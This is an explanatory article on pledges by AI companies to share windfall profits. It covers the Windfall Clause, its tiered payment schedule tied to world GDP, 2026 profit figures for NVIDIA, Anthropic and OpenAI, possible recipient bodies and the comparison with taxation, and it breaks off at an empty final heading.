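# Pledges by AI developers to share windfall profits

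## What a windfall pledge is and the argument for making one early

A windfall pledge is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, around 1% of the world's annual output. Discussions of such pledges mostly concern AI developers, which might earn more than any business in history if they could one day sell machines that do most of the work people do. The best-known form is the Windfall Clause, a contract that six researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2020.

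Profit is the money a company has left from its sales after paying its costs. It ultimately belongs to the shareholders, who own shares of the company. The company can pay profit out to them as dividends, or keep it and invest it in the hope of making each share worth more. Shareholders elect directors to oversee the business, and directors owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty. If a company pledges profits to outsiders, its directors therefore have to justify giving away money that would otherwise go to its owners. The pledge is measured against world GDP, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year.

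A windfall pledge is a company's promise, made before it has any serious prospect of a windfall, to give away part of its profits if they reach a level tied to world GDP. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses profits of 1% of world GDP as a rough threshold for a windfall. The share owed rises with profits, from nothing on ordinary earnings to half of each additional dollar at the highest levels. The money goes to an outside body, the distributor, which is the other party to the contract and passes the money on for the public's benefit.

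The trigger, profits equal to 1% of world GDP, is very high. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world GDP that year, so it would have needed roughly seventeen times its profit to reach 1%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had done so.

Several familiar arrangements resemble a windfall pledge. A windfall tax is a compulsory levy on extreme profits, and the money goes to the government that imposes it. A cap on investors' returns limits what each investor can earn on the sum put in. Under OpenAI's version, as Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* described it in 2023, first-round investors would stop earning once their stake had multiplied a hundredfold, and the surplus would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, regardless of the company's size relative to the world economy. A founder's giving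 pledge commits personal wealth rather than the company's profits, as when Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their Facebook shares in 2015. A gift of shares to a public fund transfers part of the company's ownership, so the fund gains or loses with the share price at any level of profit.

Real promises can combine features of these types. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the fund could receive a further 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. These rising payments resemble part of a windfall pledge, but they depend on Anthropic's value rather than world GDP, and the board may decline to make them. The fund is also a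 company that Anthropic owns, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), so no outside recipient could insist on the money.

### From Bostrom's paragraph to a contract

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines far more intelligent than humans should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity". He suggested that a company could honour this "common good principle" and still make money by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to all of humanity, either evenly or according to some other universal moral standard. States could make a similar commitment about their GDP. Bostrom thought the clause would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly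 any company would expect to reach the ceiling, and that wide adoption would give humankind a valuable guarantee, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

For several years nobody took the idea much further. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the 2020 report, explained why in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). People at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, liked the idea but had left it alone because they worried that directors' fiduciary duty might not allow them to promise profits away. O'Keefe arrived as an intern in summer 2018, researched the question, concluded that a company could lawfully sign, and then worked on the design. Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe became his co-authors. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe,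 Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference version, offered the proposal as a spur to debate and "not as a bullet-proof solution". O'Keefe and colleagues published the full report in January 2020.

"The Windfall Clause" changes Bostrom's sketch in three ways. It ties the trigger to world GDP, because a fixed trillion dollars, a little over 1% of world GDP in 2014, would be a shrinking share as the economy grew. It lets the company keep at least half of every extra dollar, so that the company always gains by earning more, whereas Bostrom would have had it give away everything above the ceiling. It also replaces Bostrom's moral norm, which companies might adopt, with a contract between the company and a distributor.

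They argued only that a company could sign without breaking US corporate law, that the contract could bind it, that signing would cost little in expectation, and that the idea deserved more work. They left open whether companies *should* sign, writing that they were "not very confident" the clause ought to be adopted, all things considered. When the interviewer asked why the world needs a Windfall Clause, O'Keefe answered, "I guess I wouldn't say that we need a Windfall Clause." They offered their payment schedule as an illustration and said the clause was not a replacement for taxation. They dealt only with who should benefit from advanced AI and set aside who should control it.

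The report had close ties to the companies it was meant to persuade. OpenAI was among its funders, and O'Keefe's contact address was already at OpenAI. By 2023, Vox noted, O'Keefe and Leung worked there and Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind. These ties may help explain why the proposal was designed to be acceptable to companies, but they are no reason to dismiss it, since it would cost such companies a lot of money if it ever came into force.

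### The argument, step by step

The case for making a windfall pledge early comes down to this:

1. AI may bring extreme profits to a few companies.
2. Existing institutions would share those profits badly.
3. A promise to share them is cheap while they remain improbable.
4. So companies should make the promise now.

Profits from AI could become concentrated for several reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that when software does work that employees used to do, money that went out in wages stays with the owners. Digital products also cost a lot to develop and little to copy, which favours the biggest seller. And if a system can apply what it learns in one trade to another, its owner has a reason to enter both. Economists are far from agreeing on any of this, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. If skills transfer poorly between fields, the result could be many separate monopolies,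 each too small to count as a windfall. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal for spreading ownership of AI companies across the world, notes that competition among several developers may also eliminate a substantial fraction of the profits.

A blunter objection is that no developer will ever earn a windfall. The stock market of 2026 doesn't settle the question. The L.A. Times reported that Anthropic was hoping in October for a valuation of up to $2 trillion, but 1% of world GDP is more than $1 trillion of profit every year, and a company that investors confidently expected to earn that for long would be worth many times $2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause is a tool for an unlikely case, so the objection affects how much the clause matters, not whether it works. That is fair, but it means a windfall pledge does little or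 nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI if AI profits are large but fall short of a windfall.

In the interview, O'Keefe expected existing institutions to share a windfall badly because companies exist mainly to generate returns for investors, and the investors in AI are a small group in a small set of countries. Taxes spread the money more widely, but mostly among citizens of the country that collects them, and most countries have no leading AI developer to tax. US antitrust law does not forbid a company to hold a monopoly that it won without anticompetitive conduct. Share ownership is also highly concentrated worldwide. In a 2025 paper, Bostrom puts its Gini coefficient at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything.

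Governments may do better than the argument allows. They can compel payment, and elected ones have a mandate that corporate charity lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in the short version that taxation might be preferable overall. Bostrom suggests that if the gains from AI were astronomical, one slightly generous billionaire, or a small fraction of one rich country's taxes sent abroad as aid, could provide for everyone alive. He does not rely on this, since nobody knows how generous people and states would remain after such an upheaval.

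The promise costs a company little when it is made, as an example from O'Keefe and colleagues shows. Suppose that in 2019 a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. (All sums are in 2010 dollars.) Under their payment schedule it would then owe about $488 billion a year, and they assume for simplicity that it would owe this forever. Because money due later is worth less than money today, they reduce each payment by 10% for every year of waiting. Together the payments then have a present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year. If anything, this comparison makes the promise look too expensive, because $650 million covers all the payments and Gilead's figure covers a single year. However, the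 textbook way to apply a 10% rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year rather than multiply by 0.9, which raises the expected cost to nearly $1.1 billion. Either amount is small compared with earnings of $5 trillion a year.

This estimate depends, though, on the 1% odds of a windfall and the 2060 date for the first payment. If the first payment came ten years after signing and nothing else changed, the same method would give a cost of about $17 billion. If the odds were also raised to 10%, the cost would be $170 billion, so the pledge would be expensive for a company that expects a windfall soon.

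It is also suspicious that a promise costing its maker so little is supposed to do the public so much good. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly answer that shareholders rightly discount a distant payment, while the harm of a lasting concentration of wealth and power does not shrink because it begins later. The odds also help explain how a cheap pledge could matter. If ten rival companies each had a 1% chance of the windfall, signing would be cheap for any one of them, yet there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that some company would win it. The pledge therefore protects the public only if most of the serious contenders sign, since a single signatory among the ten would leave nine-tenths of the danger in place.

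The case for signing now rests on how quickly the cost of signing can change. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that once a company has a clear prospect of windfall profits, signing becomes costly and its leaders' goodwill may fade. Bostrom had a related reason for starting early, which *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on his book, summarises as the idea that collaboration benefits from beginning before people know who will gain most from it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a society can negotiate over sharing more sensibly while times are calm than when some people have become much richer and others resent it. A company that signs early doesn't know how much AI will earn, but it doesn't have to guess if its pledge is conditional and grows with its profit.

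But a company that signs because it never expects to pay has given no evidence that it will pay. One commenter on the reading-group post predicted that everybody would favour sharing until somebody got ahead, and that the leader would then keep the gains. Early terms may also be poor, since the drafters must choose a threshold and a recipient before they know how AI will affect jobs or governments.

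In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for huge stock market listings and outlining ways to share their wealth with the public, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, though basic questions about who would benefit remained unanswered. A company in that position can hardly assume a 1% chance of a windfall four decades away, as the 2019 example did. A pledge would therefore cost its shareholders more now than it would have in 2019, and the cost rises whenever the company's prospects improve.

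## How the threshold and the payments are set

The cost of a windfall pledge depends mostly on its payment schedule, the rule that turns a year's profit into the amount the company owes. O'Keefe and colleagues call theirs the Windfall Function. They meant it only as an illustration, but it is precise enough to test on real companies.

The schedule works like an income tax with brackets. The company divides its annual pre-tax profit by world GDP. Each slice of the profit has its own marginal rate, which applies only to that slice. The dollar amounts in the table assume world GDP of $128 trillion, roughly the 2026 figure in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts.

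| Profit as a share of world GDP | In 2026 dollars | Marginal rate | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $128 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | 18.1% |
| above 10% | above $12.8 trillion | 50% | always under 50% |

A company whose profits equal 1% of world GDP, the usual threshold for a windfall, owes less than 1% of them. It owes large payments only on profits above that level.

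A company whose profit equals 2% of world GDP would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world GDP. It would owe one cent per dollar on profit between 0.1% and 1% of world GDP, which comes to 0.009% of world GDP, and twenty cents per dollar on profit between 1% and 2%, which comes to 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of world GDP, about a tenth of the company's profit.

The same steps produce the figure of $488 billion for a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues used a forecast of $268 trillion for world GDP in that year. Both the profit and the GDP forecast are in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion.

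For any profit between 1% and 10% of world GDP, the payment is 20% of the profit minus 0.191% of world GDP. Each extra dollar of profit adds 20 cents to the payment, and each extra trillion dollars of world GDP reduces it by $1.91 billion.

### Six aims behind the schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues had six aims. They wanted the amount owed to be easy for outsiders to check (transparency), to keep pace with the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and to be large enough for the problems it should relieve (adequacy). They also wanted companies to pay small sums before they reach a windfall (pre-windfall commitment), to gain from every extra dollar they earn (incentive alignment) and to remain competitive with companies that have not signed (competitiveness).

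To check how much a company owes, one needs its profit, including that of its subsidiaries, and an estimate of world GDP from an agreed body such as the World Bank. In the short version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without transformative advances in AI, but the schedule counts all profit, so applying it does not require tracing where the money came from.

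A contract would need to specify whose estimate of world GDP counts, and as of what date, because estimates change. In April 2026 the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* put that year's figure at $126.3 trillion, and by October the forecast had passed $128 trillion. That revision would reduce the payment of any company in the 20% bracket by more than $3 billion. Official figures also arrive late. According to the *Gross Domestic Product for World* page in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, the World Bank's estimate for 2025 was last updated on June 30, 2026.

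The 1% bracket is for practice. A company in it would pay about what a typical Fortune 500 firm already gives to charity, roughly 1% of pre-tax earnings. Small regular payments would get the company used to paying, push the distributor to set up its procedures while little money is at stake, and give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that profits would ever jump from the first bracket to the third. That seems right, though the practice period could be short. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) reported net income of $59.7 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 126% in a year. A company whose profit doubled every year would cross the 1% bracket in a little over three years.

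The schedule uses marginal rates so that companies keep an incentive to earn more. If a company owed 20% of all its profit once that profit reached 1% of world GDP, crossing the threshold would cost it about $256 billion, and it would have a strong reason to stay just below. Under the actual schedule, the payment rises gradually, and the company keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax.

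US federal tax takes 21% of corporate profit, so a company that could not deduct its pledge payments from taxable income would keep 59 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket and 29 cents in the 50% bracket. A 50% government tax on windfall profits would leave such a company nothing from each extra dollar in the 50% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the pledge's higher rates as resembling a second layer of taxation, and tentatively suggest that a well-designed tax could replace the payments. They left taxes out of the schedule because the subject was too complex.

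Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because the company can't reinvest money it gives away. The $488 billion in the 2060 example is more than the roughly $428 billion Americans gave to charity in 2018. Shared equally among ten billion people, though, it comes to about $49 each a year, which could help the very poorest a great deal but would not replace anyone's wages.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend the 20% rate as slightly lower than the corporate tax that companies already pay. They defend the 50% rate by arguing that a company earning more than 10% of world GDP would have hardly any competitors left. At a 20% profit margin, they reason, such a company would take in about half of all the revenue in the world. A 20% margin now looks low for such a company. In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA made $77.5 billion of operating profit on $115.8 billion of sales, a margin of 67%. At that margin,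 a company would enter the 50% bracket with sales equal to about 15% of world GDP, which leaves room for several serious rivals.

### Why the trigger is a share of world GDP

The brackets are tied to world GDP, so they rise as the economy grows. One percent of world GDP was about $858 billion in 2018 and is $1.28 trillion in 2026. If world GDP is $120 trillion, a company with $5 trillion of profit owes about $771 billion, which is 15% of its profit. If world GDP is $500 trillion, the same company's profit is exactly 1% of world GDP, and it owes $45 billion, less than 1% of its profit.

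O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against world income because they worry about one company holding a large share of it. A profit of $5 trillion is a much smaller share of a $500 trillion world income than of a $120 trillion one.

But AI might itself cause the growth. If it quadrupled world output while putting hundreds of millions of people out of work, the pledge would deliver far less help because the thresholds would have risen with output, even though the world as a whole could afford far more. The schedule works well if people share in the growth through wages, lower prices or taxes, but if they don't, a bigger economy is no reason to pay them less.

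The thresholds also depend on how economists measure world GDP. They can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which gives poorer countries' output more weight because things like haircuts and bus rides cost less there. The IMF's April forecast for 2026 was $126.3 trillion by the first method and $222.8 trillion by the second. Switching to purchasing power parity would raise every threshold by about 76%, so a developer with a $5 trillion profit would owe $574 billion instead of $759 billion.

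O'Keefe and colleagues used the World Bank's figure in current US dollars, which is converted at market exchange rates, to place the companies of 2018 relative to the thresholds. This is the fairer comparison because companies also earn their profits at market rates, but it means that currency swings move the thresholds. When the dollar strengthens, other countries' output is worth fewer dollars, so the thresholds fall and a company that reports in dollars can owe more even if world output hasn't changed.

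### Where the companies of 2026 stand

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made enough profit to pass the first bracket. It made about $111 billion, or 0.129% of world GDP. O'Keefe and colleagues did not calculate its payment, but 1% of the $25 billion above that bracket would have been about $250 million. The $111 billion and the figure they gave for Apple were profits after tax. Their schedule counts profits before tax, so both companies' profits by that measure were somewhat higher.

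NVIDIA is also in the second bracket in 2026. Its pre-tax profit for the six months to July 26 was $141.4 billion, already above the $128 billion threshold. Its net income for the following quarter was $65.3 billion. NVIDIA expects a tax rate of 16% to 18%, which implies a pre-tax profit of about $79 billion for that quarter, or about $315 billion for a year at the same pace. That is 0.25% of world GDP. Under the pledge, NVIDIA would owe 1% of its profit above $128 billion, or about $1.9 billion a year. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, so the pledge would cost it about as much as six days of dividends and share purchases.

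Using net income instead of pre-tax profit by mistake would reduce the payment to $1.3 billion. The difference is small in the 1% bracket but much larger in the next one. A company with $5 trillion of pre-tax profit and a 17% tax rate would owe $170 billion less a year if the payment were based on profit after tax.

NVIDIA's profit is still far below the windfall threshold of 1% of world GDP. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, a page from around the end of 2024, put the most profitable company at the time "several hundreds of billions of dollars" below that threshold. At its present pace, NVIDIA is about $965 billion below it. To reach it, NVIDIA's profit would have to quadruple, repeating its last doubling twice, even if world GDP did not grow.

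Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little besides develop and sell AI, are far from owing their first payment. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Yet it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

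Even with no costs, Anthropic would earn $68 billion from a year of sales at its third-quarter pace, about half of what it needs to leave the first bracket. To earn profits equal to 1% of world GDP with margins like NVIDIA's, it would have to sell about 28 times as much as it does now. Its sales had grown about twelvefold in the previous year, though growth was slowing.

### What profit leaves out

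Investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars because they expect it to earn a lot later. Under a pledge based on profit, those earnings don't count until the company makes them, which protects a young company from bills it can't pay. It also means the founders and early shareholders can become extraordinarily rich before the company owes the public anything.

Reinvestment makes the delay longer. Accounting rules generally treat research as a cost in the year the company does it, so an AI developer that spends all its income on training better models reports no profit however fast it grows. If the spending pays off, the company eventually gives no less, because it earns more and pays at a higher rate, but people who lose their jobs in the meantime still have to wait. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a worse case, in which a company wastes money just to keep its profit down.

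The schedule also treats each year separately. A company that earns 2% of world GDP in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.209% of world GDP in total. If it earned 1% in each year, it would owe 0.018%, about a twelfth as much on the same profit. A company that had lost money for a decade would also get no credit for those losses in its first highly profitable year, although income tax systems commonly allow some. Averaging profit over several years would treat steady and uneven earners alike, but it would delay the first large payment and make the bill harder to check.

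One-off accounting items can push a company's net profit far above or below the results of its underlying business. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss, mainly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Such charges typically appear when a company's value rises, because the shares promised to lenders are then worth more, so a company's success can lead it to report a loss.

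NVIDIA's accounts had the opposite distortion. Its pre-tax profit for the six months to July included $23.7 billion of gains on stakes in other companies. Most of these gains must have been on paper, since NVIDIA sold only $7.2 billion of such shares in the period. They would add $237 million to its bill in the 1% bracket, and $4.74 billion in the 20% bracket. Basing the pledge on operating profit would remove both distortions, but a company that made its fortune by owning minority stakes in successful AI developers would then have little profit to share.

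A harder problem is that the gains from AI may go to companies that never signed. NVIDIA's data center business had $107.6 billion in sales in the quarter ending in October, four times the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) breaks this down into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud computing companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Much of what the world spends on AI now becomes profit for a chip supplier. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their clause for firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall. A chipmaker doesn't clearly fit that description, and if only model developers sign, their suppliers owe nothing under the clause.

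AI developers may compete so hard on price that the gains pass to the businesses that use their systems, and from there to those businesses' owners or to shoppers. Shoppers would get their share through lower prices, without any pledge. But if the owners keep the money, the total can be enormous while no single company earns 1% of world GDP. Ten companies that each earned 0.9% would together owe 0.08% of world GDP, about $102 billion in 2026, while one company that earned the same 9% would owe 1.609%, or about $2.1 trillion. The schedule was meant to deal with concentrated wealth, so some difference is deliberate, but a twentyfold gap is hard to justify to someone who lost a job because of one of the ten companies.

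### Lower thresholds

The simplest fix is to start the higher rates at lower profits. If the 20% rate began at profits of 0.1% of world GDP, the ten companies would together owe 1.6% of world GDP, close to the 1.78% that the single giant would then owe. NVIDIA would owe about $37 billion a year, or 12% of its pre-tax profit, instead of $1.9 billion.

The objection to it is that a company already earning hundreds of billions would have to accept an immediate cost, whereas the original pledge costs little in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted payments to be neither too likely nor too unlikely, but under their own schedule, payments by AI developers now seem closer to too unlikely. An intermediate bracket would be a reasonable compromise, say 5% on profit between 0.5% and 1% of world GDP. With that bracket, NVIDIA would pay nothing extra today, and the ten companies' total would rise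 from 0.08% to 0.24% of world GDP. A rate that climbed continuously would avoid the sudden step from 1% to 20%, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that outsiders would find it harder to follow.

Another proposal is to set terms company by company, so that a firm with better odds of a windfall would promise a smaller share of it. Companies with different odds could then bear the same expected cost at signing. But the company most likely to earn a windfall would have promised the smallest share, which would defeat much of the purpose.

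Another variant caps the total dividends each share can ever pay, and everything above the cap goes to the distributor. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns was similar. This approach targets the people who would get rich rather than the company, which suits a pledge meant to limit inequality between individuals. But shareholders who reach the cap can receive no more dividends, so they have little reason to care how well the company does.

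### Market value as the trigger

O'Keefe and colleagues call a schedule based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, "especially promising". Directors can lower reported profit in many ways, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Market value also responds early, because investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years. Anthropic's market value was equal to 1.4% of world GDP on its first day of trading.

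O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a company might owe money under this version without making a profit. If the existing brackets were applied to Anthropic's market value, it would owe about $105 billion a year, more than its annual sales at the third-quarter pace, so the thresholds would have to be much higher. If investors pay twenty times after-tax earnings, a company that earns 1% of world GDP is worth around $20 trillion, or roughly 16% of world GDP. But investors might pay ten times earnings, or forty, depending on interest rates and their mood, and the drafters would have to choose one multiple in advance.

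Share prices also fluctuate. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell below their offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026). That fall took more than $250 billion off the company's value. Under the brackets above, it would have cut the payment due roughly in half, though nothing comparable had happened to the business. Using an average price over a year or more would help, but it would not protect a company that paid out cash based on expected profits that never came.

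### Paying in shares

A company that pays in new shares doesn't need cash to do it. Suppose it has 100 shares and has promised to issue 25 new ones to the distributor when its profit passes 1% of world GDP. The distributor then owns 25 of 125 shares, or 20% of the company, and the existing shareholders' portion falls from 100% to 80%, which is called dilution. The existing shareholders bear the whole cost.

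This example fails the test of incentive alignment because shareholders lose a fifth of their stake when the company crosses the threshold, and profit must then grow by another 25% before they are as well off as they were just below it. Issuing the shares in many small steps would solve this problem. Anthropic's proposed public benefit fund could grow in such steps as the company's value rose, so it combines payment in shares with a trigger based on market value.

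Shares deal with the reinvestment problem better than cash does, at least once the distributor has them. If the company spends all its income on growth, the distributor's stake grows in value along with the other shareholders' stakes. Turning that stake into money is slower, because a small shareholder can't force the company to pay dividends and may have to sell, and large sales lower the price. Five percent of Anthropic at its first-day value is worth about $87 billion, more than the $81 billion the company raised in the largest stock market listing on record.

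O'Keefe and colleagues suggest contingent convertible bonds as one way to set up the payments. The company gives the distributor bonds at signing, and the distributor can exchange them for shares only if the company earns a windfall.

The main legal complication is control of the company. When control of a Delaware company is about to change hands, courts can require its directors to seek the best price for shareholders, under a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Bonds that could convert into a majority of the votes would probably trigger that rule. Limiting the distributor to a minority stake or to shares without votes avoids the problem, as does using a bond that never converts but pays more when profits are high. Such a bond is the cash schedule in another form. Without votes, the distributor would share in the company's wealth but have no say in how the company used its technology.

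O'Keefe and colleagues see another advantage in paying with shares if the company needs to raise money after signing. It could sell new investors preferred shares, whose claim on windfall profits ranks ahead of the distributor's, so the pledge would not deter them. Creating these shares might require the company to amend its charter. Issuing them could also weaken the pledge, because each round would give more investors a claim ahead of the distributor's. A contract that paid in shares would therefore need to limit how many preferred shares the company could issue, and a lower limit would make it harder to raise money.

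## Who would receive the money, and whether a tax would do better

Whether a signatory pays in cash or in shares, somebody has to receive the payments and decide what to do with them. In the 2060 example, the distributor would take in $488 billion a year, more than most governments spend today. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed four tests for such a body and sketched three candidates, none of which passes all four comfortably.

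A distributor of the money can be judged on effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and company buy-in. An effective distributor does as much good as possible with each dollar or, on a narrower reading, repairs the harm that AI itself causes, such as unemployment. An accountable one has safeguards against managers who favour their own country or friends, such as written reasons for big decisions, a second signature on every payment and rewards for whistleblowers. Legitimacy requires that everyone have some say, perhaps through the right to elect managers or sue them. Companies also have to like the arrangement, since nobody can force them to sign.

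These aims conflict. Letting a company influence the spending would help persuade it to sign, but would also strengthen the objection that chief executives would control the money. If everyone on Earth voted on how to spend it, they might well choose equal cash payments, although the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash.

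### Three possible distributors

Experts from fields such as public health and economics would manage the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and make grants to the projects with the best evidence of improving people's lives. Several managers, or a majority, would have to approve each grant. They would come from different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest anonymous votes and a cap on what any one country could receive, so that a government would gain little by corrupting one manager.

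Suing the managers of such a fund would normally be difficult, because in the United States usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The fund's charter would name an outside party, a "contract plaintiff", with the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglected the fund's purpose.

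The people the fund is meant to help would have no such right and would elect nobody, which is the design's greatest weakness. A farmer in Malawi and a laid-off accountant in Ohio would both depend on a committee's view of what improves welfare, and the accountant would probably get nothing, because the cheapest ways to do good are mostly in the poorest countries. One possible fix is to guarantee every country a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. That would gain political support but make the fund somewhat less effective.

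The Windfall Trust would make all living people, or perhaps all adults, equal beneficiaries of a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees manage property on behalf of others. The trustees would decide how much to pay out and how much to invest for later generations. In theory, billions of beneficiaries could hold them to their legal duties. To limit the loss if a host government seized the money, the company could pay into trusts in several countries and stop paying into any that a government had captured.

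A right that everyone holds equally isn't worth much to any one person, though. An equal share of the $488 billion among ten billion people would be about $49 a year, or 13 cents a day, and few people would hire a lawyer over that. According to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, Alaska's Permanent Fund, which shares out the state's oil revenue, typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. To pay even $1,000 to each of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the trust would need a single signatory with a profit of nearly $25 trillion, about 19% of world GDP. If the $488 billion went only to the poorest billion people, each would get $488, which is a lot for someone living on a dollar or two a day, but people would no longer have equal rights to the money.

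The trust is also the hardest of the three to run. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the law would treat it as charitable and how to administer a trust for so many people, some of whom have no bank account or identity papers. Its one advantage for shareholders over the other designs is that the trustees could use some of the money to buy the company or its assets, perhaps with the approval of most beneficiaries, which would return part of the pledge to investors.

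The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger. An oversight body would decide which teams to create, fund or close, such as one for health and another for infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on its board. A contract plaintiff could sue over misuse here too.

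AI companies would probably like this design best, and it is also the one their interests could influence most. The teams would buy computing power and AI systems, and the obvious seller is the company that made the windfall. Because the public might dislike seeing pledged money return to the company as sales, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could supply its systems free, if a team asked for them, and deduct their value from what it owes. But if a service sells for a dollar and costs 30 cents to provide, a company that deducts the full price settles a dollar of its pledge for 30 cents. The fund would also commit to using AI before anyone knew which problems AI was good at solving, although one team could tackle unemployment by paying people to do useful things that no market pays for.

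### The case for a tax

An elected government can compel payment, and it has a better claim to decide how to spend the money than any of these bodies, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, argues that taxation serves to make the whole economic system legitimate, and that this benefit may far outweigh the loss of any investment that taxes on capital discourage. A gift from the company does less for legitimacy, because the company still decides whether to give it.

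The biggest practical advantage of a tax is that it covers companies that did not sign a pledge, so one on high profits would reach a chipmaker such as NVIDIA as well as the model developers. A tax can also start much earlier. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies hand half of their equity to a public fund. The bill would apply to a new company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, and the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). By contrast, a signatory to the Windfall Clause owes nothing until its annual profit passes about $128 billion. Sanders took up the framework of Polcz and Bearer-Friend, who argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that it is a mistake to rely on voluntary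 stakes, such as the 5% stake OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the US government.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the best tax depends on how far AI has replaced people. While people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces, they would rely mainly on taxing consumption, including what consumers pay for AI services. Taxes on robots or computing power would discourage useful investment at this stage. Later, AI systems might run businesses themselves and reinvest nearly everything in more data centres and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at around 4% in their simplest model. A windfall pledge would work poorly at that stage, because it counts only profit and such businesses might report hardly any.

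They also explain why a windfall is a good thing to tax. Economists use the word rent for a return beyond what was needed to attract the investment, so taxing it doesn't discourage investment. An AI windfall looks like rent, but some of it may be a reward for risk. If ten developers each had a one-in-ten chance of success, investors would have put money into all ten only because the winner's profits could cover the losses on the other nine. This is a bigger problem for a surprise tax on the winner than for a pledge, because investors can read a pledge's terms before they buy.

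People who want to tax the gains from AI disagree about whether AI should have its own tax. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* predicts that such a tax would do far less than its supporters hope, and recommends stronger taxes on capital income generally.

### The case for a pledge

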